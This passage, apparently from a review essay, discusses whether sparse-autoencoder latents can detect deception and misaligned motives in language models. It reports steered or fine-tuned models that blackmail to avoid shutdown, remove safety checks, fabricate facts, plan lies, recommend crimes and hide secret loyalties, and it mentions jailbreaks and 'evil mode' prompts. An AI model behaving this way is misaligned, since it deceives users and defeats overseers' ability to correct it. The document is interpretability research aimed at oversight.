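Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tried this for harmful intent in a 2025 post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's safety training, and some prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

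A probe on the model's ordinary activations was nearly perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about five or more latents came close to the activation probe on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionaries further on conversations closed about half the gap.

The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers used the layer where probing was most reliable. Missing latents explain part of it. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts, but 0.002 lower on familiar ones. Absorption alone wouldn't cause this drop, because the reconstruction stays exact in the δ proof.

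The failure of the single latent is harder to explain. Absorption would contribute if a general "harmful request" latent missed requests about subjects that have their own latents, such as weapons or drugs. Ordinary splitting would have a similar effect. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single latent for it. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, because nobody checked which prompts the best latent missed.

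In the comments, interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalize better than ordinary ones. Marks argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers improve when they depend on a few understandable concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. According to a reply, the update against SAEs did draw on several other failures too, but such a large gap still suggests the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. The objection applies most strongly to the results for many latents, since the single-latent result is a problem for an overseer who wants one reliable latent, whatever its cause.

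Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) make the closest comparison for lies in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They used layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset that includes fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. The table gives the AUROC of their standard linear probe. The "ceiling" columns are for probes trained on part of each test dataset, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

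| Kind of lie | Ordinary activations | SAE latents | Ceiling, ordinary | Ceiling, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, meant to convince the user | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

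The SAE latents offered no clear advantage. Moustafa and colleagues write that the latents improved some scores in the two hazardous settings, but the largest AUROC gain there for any type of probe was 0.01, and the researchers didn't test for statistical significance.

Absorption can't explain these failures, because the probes could read every latent, and probes on the ordinary activations did about as badly. Missing latents aren't a good explanation either, since the ceilings are nearly the same with and without the SAE. The main problem seems to be that the probes didn't generalize from one set of lies to the others. The choice of layer may have made this worse. In another model, Mistral Small 3.1, the same type of probe scored 0.64 on the hazardous multiple-choice questions at an early layer but only 0.31 at a later one.

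Reading many latents therefore protects an overseer against absorption but not against a probe that has learned the wrong thing. It also weakens the case for using a dictionary at all. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that adding SAE probes to a combination of other methods gave no consistent improvement.

### Measuring absorption for lies

No published study appears to have measured an absorption rate for lying or any other deception concept. The existing measurements, including the one in *SAEBench*, test for the first letter of a word. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on a new type of SAE, describes the first step of that test as training a probe to establish the "ground-truth" directions. Treating the probe as ground truth is reasonable for spelling, because anyone can check which letter a word starts with and the probes are accurate.

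Lie detectors are not yet accurate enough to serve as the probe in the absorption test. *The Geometry of Lies* tested six detectors, each set to flag 1% of honest answers in each dataset. None caught half the lies on any model, and the best caught 47%. The absorption test counts only cases that the probe classifies correctly, so using one of these detectors would exclude more than half of the lies. The remaining lies would probably be the most obvious ones.

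Labelling statements as lies is a more basic difficulty, because a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, and so the labeller has to know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda show how easy it is to mislabel a statement. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed its beliefs, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

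Role-play causes a similar problem. In another of their examples, Gemini had to play a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. It answered with stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if writing fiction. If a dataset labelled this response a lie, a "lying" latent that did not fire would appear to have missed a case. If a role-play latent fired instead and its direction partly aligned with the probe's, the test could even count this as absorption.

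Newer datasets solve some of these problems. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses statements from Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection. It labels whether a player has a deceptive role separately from whether the player's statement is false given what that player knows. A judge model checks each statement twice, and the dataset keeps only those with matching verdicts. But honest players rarely lie, so all 1,616 of their false statements come from models instructed to assert a specific falsehood. A latent that fires on these might be responding to the instruction.

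*The Geometry of Lies* controls for wording instead. It uses the same denial after every question, so the only difference is whether the model knows the answer. A direction built this way separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, and narrowly on a third.

An absorption test for lying would need several kinds of lies, evidence in each case that the model believed otherwise, and honest statements with similar wording. It would also need a single probe that worked on every kind of lie, because separate probes wouldn't show that the kinds share a parent feature. Researchers could then look for lies on which the general "lying" latent did not activate and check whether a more specific latent supplied the probe's direction.

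Confirming that the model uses that direction would be harder than it was for spelling, because a lie has no single correct next token on which to measure an ablation's effect. Researchers would have to measure another outcome, such as whether the model maintains the lie when questioned. *SAEBench*'s version of the test avoids ablation, but its result would depend entirely on whether the probe had found the direction for lying.

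## Which latent, if any, corresponds to a motive

A motive is an internal state that drives and explains a model's behaviour across many situations. An overseer who found one could predict what the model would do in a situation nobody had tested. A latent labelled "deception" may track something much simpler, and even if it fired on every lie the model told, it might not explain why the model lies.

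### Four things a "deception" latent might track

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Knowing about lies can mean representing the subject of lying or judging that someone in particular is lying, and a model can do the first without the second. A model can also be capable of lying without any latent tracking that capability from one token to the next. Actually lying is an act, whereas a motive would be a standing aim that exists before the lie and may persist while the model says only true things.

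Suppose a model sells kitchen appliances and has acquired the aim of misleading customers whenever that helps a sale. The table shows when an ideal latent for each of the four things would fire.

| What the model does | Subject of lying | Someone else's lie | Model's own lie | Standing aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what perjury is | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reads a customer's false claim about a receipt | Possibly | Yes | No | No |
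| Says that an out-of-stock oven is in stock | Possibly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misleads a customer with true but selective facts | No | No | No | Yes |

In the last case there is no false statement to detect, so only a latent for the aim would help.

The usual ways of describing a latent don't separate these possibilities well. In preliminary results published in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner compared several latents related to desperation. Similar passages activated these latents, and the latents promoted similar words. The researchers increased each latent's activation while Claude Haiku 4.5 played an AI assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. One latent made the model blackmail that person, and the others had no effect. The effective latent was connected to later latents for acting on desperation,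 while the others were connected to latents for discussing it.

The same researchers assembled ten groups of deliberately similar latents, each with one latent that changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to identify that latent. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each latent most strongly, and 0.381 when it also saw which later latents each one influenced. Latents are usually labeled from the passages that activate them most strongly, but on these hard cases those passages alone let Opus do only slightly better than guessing.

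### The most general latent

A motive should explain behaviour in many situations, so a general "deception" latent might be a better candidate than one for insurance fraud or false excuses.

The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tasks and looked for latents that had become more active. One of them fired strongly on conversations in which a character lies to or deceives another. When the researchers turned it up in the original GPT-4o, the model became more likely to:

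- answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer;
- remove safety checks that got in the way of its task;
- invent facts about events after its training data ended.

A latent that seems to recognize deception between characters can therefore affect the model's own conduct, though it wasn't always the strongest influence. A latent for descriptions of crimes had the largest effect on the removal of safety checks, and another latent had a larger effect than the deception latent on the false confidence. A latent can cover every subject in which deception comes up without being the main cause of any deceptive act.

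Generality is also the property most likely to be lost when the dictionary size changes. In a larger dictionary, a general latent may split into narrower ones, or absorption may stop it from firing on some examples it should cover. In a smaller dictionary, the most general latent might cover crime and betrayal as well as deception. Wang and colleagues used one dictionary, with 2.1 million latents, and report no results for other sizes.

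### The latent with the largest causal effect

A motive must also drive behaviour, so researchers could rank latents by their effects instead. This ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by activity. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball (Sacramento). Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose ablation had the largest effect on that answer. The latent for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five with the largest effect but ranked only 70th by activity.

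Ablating every latent in a large dictionary would take too long, so researchers often estimate the effects with a method called attribution. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use this version:

attributionᵢ = −(g · dᵢ)((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. The gradient g measures how the model's loss on a particular completion changes as the activation moves. The formula multiplies the change in loss per unit moved along dᵢ by how far the activation is from its average in that direction.

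Suppose the activation is 10 units above average along latent A's direction, and each unit lowers the loss by 0.01. A's attribution is 0.1. If the activation is only 2 units above average along latent B's direction, but each unit lowers the loss by 0.2, B's attribution is 0.4, four times A's, although A looks more prominent. A similar estimate worked well in the Kobe Bryant example, where eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects. But Templeton and colleagues call this example "somewhat cherry-picked", and it involves recalling a fact rather than pursuing an aim.

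The steering experiments in *Scaling Monosemanticity* bear more directly on motive. With a latent for secrecy held at five times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. This shows that the model can plan a lie and that the latent can cause it to do so, but not that the same latent is responsible when the model lies without steering.

A latent for internal conflict was active just before the model falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. Raising this latent to twice its normal maximum made the model reveal the word and admit that it couldn't forget it. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

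If internal conflict had been the motive for the false claim, amplifying the internal conflict latent should have made the model stick to the claim. It had the opposite effect, so the latent may represent a tension that leads to honesty when it is strong enough. Two latents with quite different labels also led to the same admission, so a change in output after steering is weak evidence of what usually causes that output. All three latents come from the 1M dictionary, and Templeton and colleagues don't report repeating the experiments with the two larger dictionaries.

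The effect of steering also depends on its strength. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steers a model with directions taken from its activations instead of SAE latents. One direction came from responses in which the model deceived without being told to. Subtracting it at half strength lowered a judge's average score for fabrication from 6.2 to 2.3, but subtracting it at full strength raised the score to 20.4. The responses at full strength were still coherent, and six random directions of the same strength gave scores between 4.1 and 10.5. A direction from prompts that instructed the model to deceive reduced fabrication more reliably, lowering the score to 1.3 at full strength.

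### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues' main experiment is probably the strongest case for a single latent that controls a model's general behaviour. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

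The researchers ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen. They steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to play a character without limits. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its change in activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

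This latent affects what the model does across many subjects. But Wang and colleagues interpret it as a simulated character, which is different from an aim. When they turned it up, the model answered like a comically evil villain, but this behavior doesn't show what the model is trying to achieve, if anything.

No single latent explained all of the misbehaviour. Turning up the "toxic persona" latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, while turning up a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any single latent.

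Misalignment also involved latents that had become less active. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the latent whose activity fell most fires at the start of the assistant's replies. Turning it back up reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the fine-tuned models. Many of the latents that could restore good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when turned down in the original model, which suggests that they protect against misalignment. An overseer who watched only the toxic persona latent would miss these decreases in activity.

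A different way of choosing candidates can also put a different latent first. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared good and bad completions of the same prompts and ranked latents by the difference in attribution. The same latent came first for a model with emergent misalignment and for another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. When they amplified it in a well-behaved model, misalignment rose by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. They named it "provocative" because it activates on heated political writing and makes the model's language extreme. They don't say whether it is the same as the toxic persona latent.

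This result is evidence against inferring a motive from the size of an effect. Malice might explain harmful advice, and a wish to please might explain excessive agreement, but neither explains both very well. The two behaviours may share a tendency to go too far.

All three OpenAI studies use dictionaries of about two million latents, and none reports a comparison with another size. The closest thing to a check is a reproduction in four open models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). It used dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for three of the models and 262,000 for the largest, Gemma 3 27B.

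The latent that stood out in Gemma 3 fires on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Turning it up made 62% of responses misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, three latents each made more than 30% of responses misaligned. On the same prompt, one led to megalomania, another to rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and the third to rhetoric about mobilizing the masses.

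Latents with this kind of power therefore aren't unique to GPT-4o. Some models have one and others have several, but the study can't show how much dictionary size contributes to this difference because each model had dictionaries of only one size. The single dominant latent appeared in the larger dictionary, whereas splitting alone would predict it in the smaller one, but the larger dictionary also came from a different and much larger model. Arditi and Chen had already found three of the four effective latents in Llama. This shows agreement between two ways of selecting latents, but not between dictionaries, because Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAEs.

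### The whole family of latents

If a concept breaks into many latents, perhaps the motive corresponds to all of them together. There is a good mathematical reason to consider this. Let p be the direction of the general concept. The total amount of p that a dictionary's latents supply is

Σᵢ fᵢ(x)(dᵢ · p)

In the earlier splitting example, whichever of the three narrow latents fires supplies all of p, so the total is 1. In the absorption example, the parent latent supplies 1 − δ and the child latent supplies δ, so the total is also 1. Splitting and absorption change which latents carry the concept, but not their total contribution.

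When the reconstruction is exact and its constant vector is zero, the total is x · p, which a linear probe along p would measure without any dictionary. The family works across dictionary sizes because the total no longer depends on the dictionary. Someone still has to find p or decide which latents belong to the family.

The best evidence that a motive corresponds to a group of directions comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which did not use an SAE. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write a response, then ran that response through the model under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. In each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference,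 which define a subspace. Subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with about 0.0008 expected for random subspaces.

Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. When Nadaf added the shared subspace to the original model, up to 45.4% of responses were misaligned. But removing the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. The subspace may therefore carry something the model needs to learn from bad examples, rather than specifically a motive for behaving badly elsewhere. The results also come from a single model.

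Families of SAE latents are harder to interpret because the selection method can include unrelated latents. For example, the 112 latents that Lim and colleagues selected only had to change whether the model kept a secret when steered by five times their original activation. This test identifies latents that can interfere with the behaviour, which may include many that don't normally cause it.

A family of latents can also separate two kinds of behaviour by detecting their subject matter. A second experiment in *The Secret Agenda* tested Llama models on 149 scenarios that included an incentive to trade on inside information. Plots of the latents' combined activity clearly separated responses that made the trade from refusals. But the four latents identified as most useful for this had labels about quantity fields in data, market regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades.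 They could have separated the responses only because one group contained a trade.

If a family corresponded to one motive, changing it should have similar effects wherever that motive operates. O'Brien and colleagues used their sycophancy probe to choose about 3% of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B and retrained only those. The share of sycophantic choices fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on questions about philosophy. On political questions it rose from 50% to 80%, so the results don't look like the weakening of a single wish to please. Guessing between the two options would also give 50%, so some of the improvement on the first two topics may mean that the model had become indifferent.

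None of these studies compares families of latents from dictionaries of different sizes. Researchers could do this fairly simply by selecting the family separately at each size, then checking whether the resulting subspaces overlap and whether removing them has the same effect.

### No latent at all

A motive may also have no corresponding direction or small group of directions. In the appliance example, the model misleads customers only when that helps a sale. This connection between situation and action could be spread across the model's weights, and the latents might represent only the facts it depends on, such as the customer's doubts or the chance of a sale. Similarly, the chess program plays discovered attacks without a component that represents them.

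Nadaf's other results offer some support. After fine-tuning, three different edits to the weights failed to remove the disposition to misbehave. In the clearest case, about 97% of the structure carrying the disposition re-formed inside the subspace the edit had cleared. The disposition seems to be expressed in that subspace but produced elsewhere in the model.

An SAE may also encode too little text at once to capture an aim, since it encodes one token at a time and an aim should last for a whole conversation or longer. In the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson describe an SAE trained on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. They tested it on a response that wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the new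 SAE's most active latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. That latent is closer to describing what the response does than what it is about, but a single turn is still too short to show an aim.

Some single latents strongly affect behaviour, which counts against ruling out the possibility that one corresponds to a motive. The persona latents are one example. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes another, in which one refusal-related latent accounted for most of a model's withholding of correct answers. But controlling a behaviour doesn't show that a latent corresponds to the motive for it.

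Latents can help people discover a model's aim even if no latent represents it. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. According to Wang and colleagues, some teams used SAEs to identify the problem behaviour and trace it to the training data. The latents provided clues, but the conclusion also rested on the behaviour and the data. Such a result might depend less on dictionary size than a claim about one latent does, because a different dictionary could provide a different clue to the same aim. Wang and colleagues don't mention any repeat of the audit with a different dictionary size.

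Finding a model's aim does not always require looking inside the model. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, and not to admit them. Interpretability tools sometimes helped an automated investigator, but it did best with tools that only send the model prompts and collect its responses.

### Tests for a motive claim

Someone who claims that a latent, or a family of latents, corresponds to a motive to deceive should be able to show five things.

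1. **It tracks the model's own conduct.** It should fire when the model lies in words that don't mention lying, and stay silent when the model discusses deception or reads about it. It should also fire on lies that nobody instructed the model to tell.

2. **It is present when the model isn't lying.** In the appliance example, it should fire while the model misleads a customer with true statements, and its activity should predict lies in later conversations. The toxic persona latent has passed a weak version of this test. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the resulting models still scored zero for misalignment.

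3. **It works in both directions, at realistic strengths.** Turning it up should produce deception and turning it down should prevent it, without pushing it far beyond its usual range. These two effects can come apart. Vetter and colleagues found that the latents that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it. The effects should also be much larger than those of comparable latents. When Vetter and colleagues steered with random latents that had also become more active after fine-tuning, those latents almost never caused coherent misalignment.

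4. **It explains the right range of behaviour.** A model with an aim should find another way to achieve it when the first is blocked. If the appliance seller can no longer lie about stock, it should mislead customers about delivery or price, and turning the latent down should stop all of these. It should leave unrelated faults alone. Wang and colleagues found, for example, that the toxic persona latent was not very active in models that gave misaligned answers after training on human-written data, which suggests that those answers had a different cause.

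5. **It survives a change of dictionary.** Researchers should repeat the whole search at several sizes, without using the first result to guide the others. The latents needn't match one for one. If one latent has become five, the five together should fire on the same cases and have the same effect.

No latent described here has passed all five tests. Gemma 2 9B would be a convenient place to start on the last test, because Gemma Scope already includes dictionaries of several sizes for it. Vetter and colleagues found three latents in one of these dictionaries that produced different kinds of misalignment. Repeating their search in a smaller dictionary would show whether a single latent there produces all three kinds.

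## Whether any one dictionary can be authoritative

If researchers knew that one dictionary was the right one, they would not need to repeat a search for a motive at several dictionary sizes. A dictionary could count as the right one if its units were canonical. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions of it), complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). An overseer could use a canonical dictionary as an inventory of the model, because if it had no latent for a certain motive, the model would have no such feature.

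### Completeness and SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues test completeness by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one for the same layer, a method they call SAE stitching. The stitched reconstruction adds up both groups of latents:

x̂ = c + Σ (latents of the smaller dictionary) fᵢ(x) dᵢ + Σ (inserted latents) fⱼ(x) dⱼ

where c is a weighted average of the two dictionaries' constant vectors. If an inserted latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller dictionary probably had that information already, and the reconstruction now counts it twice.

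There are too many combinations of latents to test them all, so the method sorts them by direction:

1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one.
2. Call the latent "novel" if that cosine similarity is below 0.7, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise.
3. Insert the novel latents one at a time and measure the error.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to all the latents it resembles in the smaller dictionary, then swap each linked group as a whole, so that nothing counts twice.

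The cutoff of 0.7 came from inserting latents one at a time. Latents below the cutoff tended to lower the error, while those above it tended to raise it.

The main experiments used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding all of these novel latents to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The second-smallest dictionary's error is 18% lower than the smallest one's, so concepts that the smallest one lacked account for roughly half of the difference. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". Where it fires, the smallest dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, about twice the increase in the second-smallest dictionary.

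The same procedure worked on two Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, although the cutoff had to be 0.4. In GPT-2, the last doubling in dictionary size still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14. So none of these dictionaries looks complete, though some of that improvement could come from splitting.

Much larger dictionaries also have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary of 34 million latents, for example, has no latent for some London boroughs. Several related latents could still identify a missing borough together, so a "complete" dictionary can mean one with a latent for every concept or one with enough latents to reconstruct every activation. An overseer who looks for a motive by its label needs a latent for every concept, which is harder to achieve.

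A weakness of stitching, as Shi and colleagues point out, is that similarity varies continuously, so the line between a novel latent and a finer version of an old one is partly a matter of choice. Direction alone also reveals little about when a latent fires. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or always fire together and have perpendicular directions, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, similarity in direction and similarity in firing mostly agreed. Above a directional similarity of 0.5, one measure explained 87% of the variation in the other. The proof is therefore a reason to check both measures, but it doesn't overturn the stitching results.

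### Atomicity and meta-SAEs

Stitching also revealed latents in the larger dictionaries that each resembled several latents in a smaller one. This suggests composition, in which a single latent represents a combination of concepts, rather than splitting, in which one latent becomes several.

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Suppose every figure is red, green or blue, and is a circle, a square or a triangle. Six latents are enough to describe all the figures, one for each colour and one for each shape. A blue square then activates two latents, and if "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the sparsity penalty is 2. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, can represent the blue square with a single latent along the diagonal, which lowers the penalty to √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the figures perfectly, so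 the penalty favours the nine latents if there is room for them. Being blue doesn't imply being square, and the penalty is lower only because one latent is active instead of two.

The same pressure could split safety concepts. A dictionary with enough latents might have one for flattery about code and another for flattery about poetry, but none for flattery in general.

To find out whether real latents are compositions, the researchers trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the first one's decoder directions instead of on a model's activations. The first SAE was a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 decoder directions. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

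The best-known result is a latent for Albert Einstein. Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier post on the same work, list its six meta-latents with their strengths:

| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
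| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

Bart and colleagues explain why this should happen. The concept of Einstein always comes with Germany, physics and fame, so the sparsest solution is for the Einstein latent to supply those directions too. This is the same process as absorption, described in terms of the child latent, Einstein. The parent latent, "German", doesn't need to fire on Einstein if the Einstein latent already supplies the German direction.

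To test the decompositions more widely, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The decompositions therefore carry information about most latents, but they are far from exact, since the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions.

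The evidence doesn't show that the meta-latents are the atoms. They closely resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary with about 3,000 latents, and replacing them with the nearest ordinary latents made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Bart and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the true atoms, and they note that "Einstein" may be a better unit than "man" for some purposes. Shi and colleagues add that a meta-SAE decomposes the SAE's weights, so it doesn't show that the model builds its concept of Einstein from the same parts.

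The post describes an informal test that used meta-latents to make GPT-2 associate Tokyo with French and the euro while still placing it in Japan. This shows that meta-latents can be useful for changing specific associations, but the test covered only three cities and didn't check for damage to the model's other abilities.

### Uniqueness and random seeds

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. If dictionaries were unique, the seed would affect only the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the latents of the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner,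 each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only about 30% of their latents, compared with 42% for dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. The fraction of latents found in only one dictionary fell only slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

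Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in the titles of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. Each run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run finds.

Agreement between dictionaries fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. It was higher among dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty than among TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation, even when both types had the same number of active latents.

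Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this in more detail for GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents and counted how often each latent in one dictionary had a close match in the others. A latent was stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE:

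| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable dictionaries here also had the worst reconstructions. More training didn't eliminate instability in the TopK dictionaries, where the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

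These figures seem hard to reconcile with a control experiment by Leask and colleagues, in which 94% of the latents in one dictionary had a close match in another of the same size. But that experiment used small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 and compared only decoder directions, and all of these choices make close matches more likely. "About 30%" is therefore a result for one large dictionary under a strict test, rather than a general rate for SAEs.

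Mathematically, some disagreement between dictionaries is expected. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that when a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, many different dictionaries can produce the same reconstruction. Only strong assumptions about the data guarantee a unique dictionary. Even for a fixed dictionary, the standard guarantee that an activation has only one description with m latents requires every set of 2m directions to be linearly independent. Split latents that point in nearly the same direction come close to violating this condition.

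### Two auditors and one transcript

One could argue from these results that no dictionary can give an authoritative reading of a model's motives. The argument is that a reading is authoritative only if it doesn't depend on arbitrary choices, and the latents depend on dictionary size and seed, which are both arbitrary.

In a hypothetical case, an AI bookkeeping assistant tells a client, "All your invoices have been reconciled." Two auditors examine the model's activation at the end of that sentence, but neither can see the accounts. The activation is x = 3p + 4c, where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors, p for deception and c for reporting finished work.

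| | First auditor | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 16,000 latents | 1 million latents |
| Active latents | "Deception" (p) at 3, "finished work" (c) at 4 | "Finished work" (0.6p + 0.8c) at 5 |
| Reconstruction | 3p + 4c | 3p + 4c |
| Sparsity penalty, before multiplying by λ | 7 | 5 |
| Verdict | The model is deceiving the client | The model is making a routine report |

The second dictionary also has a "deception" latent, but the "finished work" latent has absorbed it on false claims that a job is done. The label "finished work" doesn't reflect this, because whoever chose it saw passages in which people said a job was done and couldn't tell from them that the claims were false.

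The second auditor is wrong in this case, but the same two verdicts could arise if the first auditor were wrong. Small dictionaries tend to merge concepts that often occur together. Suppose the activation is instead 3q + 4c, where q is the direction for confidential records, and the first dictionary has one latent for both deception and confidentiality. If that latent's strongest examples all involve deception, it will be labeled "deception" and will raise a false alarm. The larger dictionary has separate latents for the two concepts, which avoids the error. The auditors therefore can't decide which verdict is right just by knowing which dictionary is larger.

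A linear probe for p could settle the matter, since it would read 3 in the first version and 0 in the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, notes that comparing a latent with a probe can reveal absorption. Here the comparison would flag the second auditor's "finished work" latent, whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with p. But nobody has a reliable probe for deception yet, and if the auditors used one, the probe would be the authority instead of either dictionary.

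The argument has limits. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they tested two fairly small models. Their results show that making SAEs larger is unlikely to produce canonical units, but they don't show that a model has no motives or that no other method could find them. The argument also applies only to verdicts that change with the dictionary. If both auditors had reached the same verdict, the differences between their lists might not have mattered.

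### Choosing the size that suits the task

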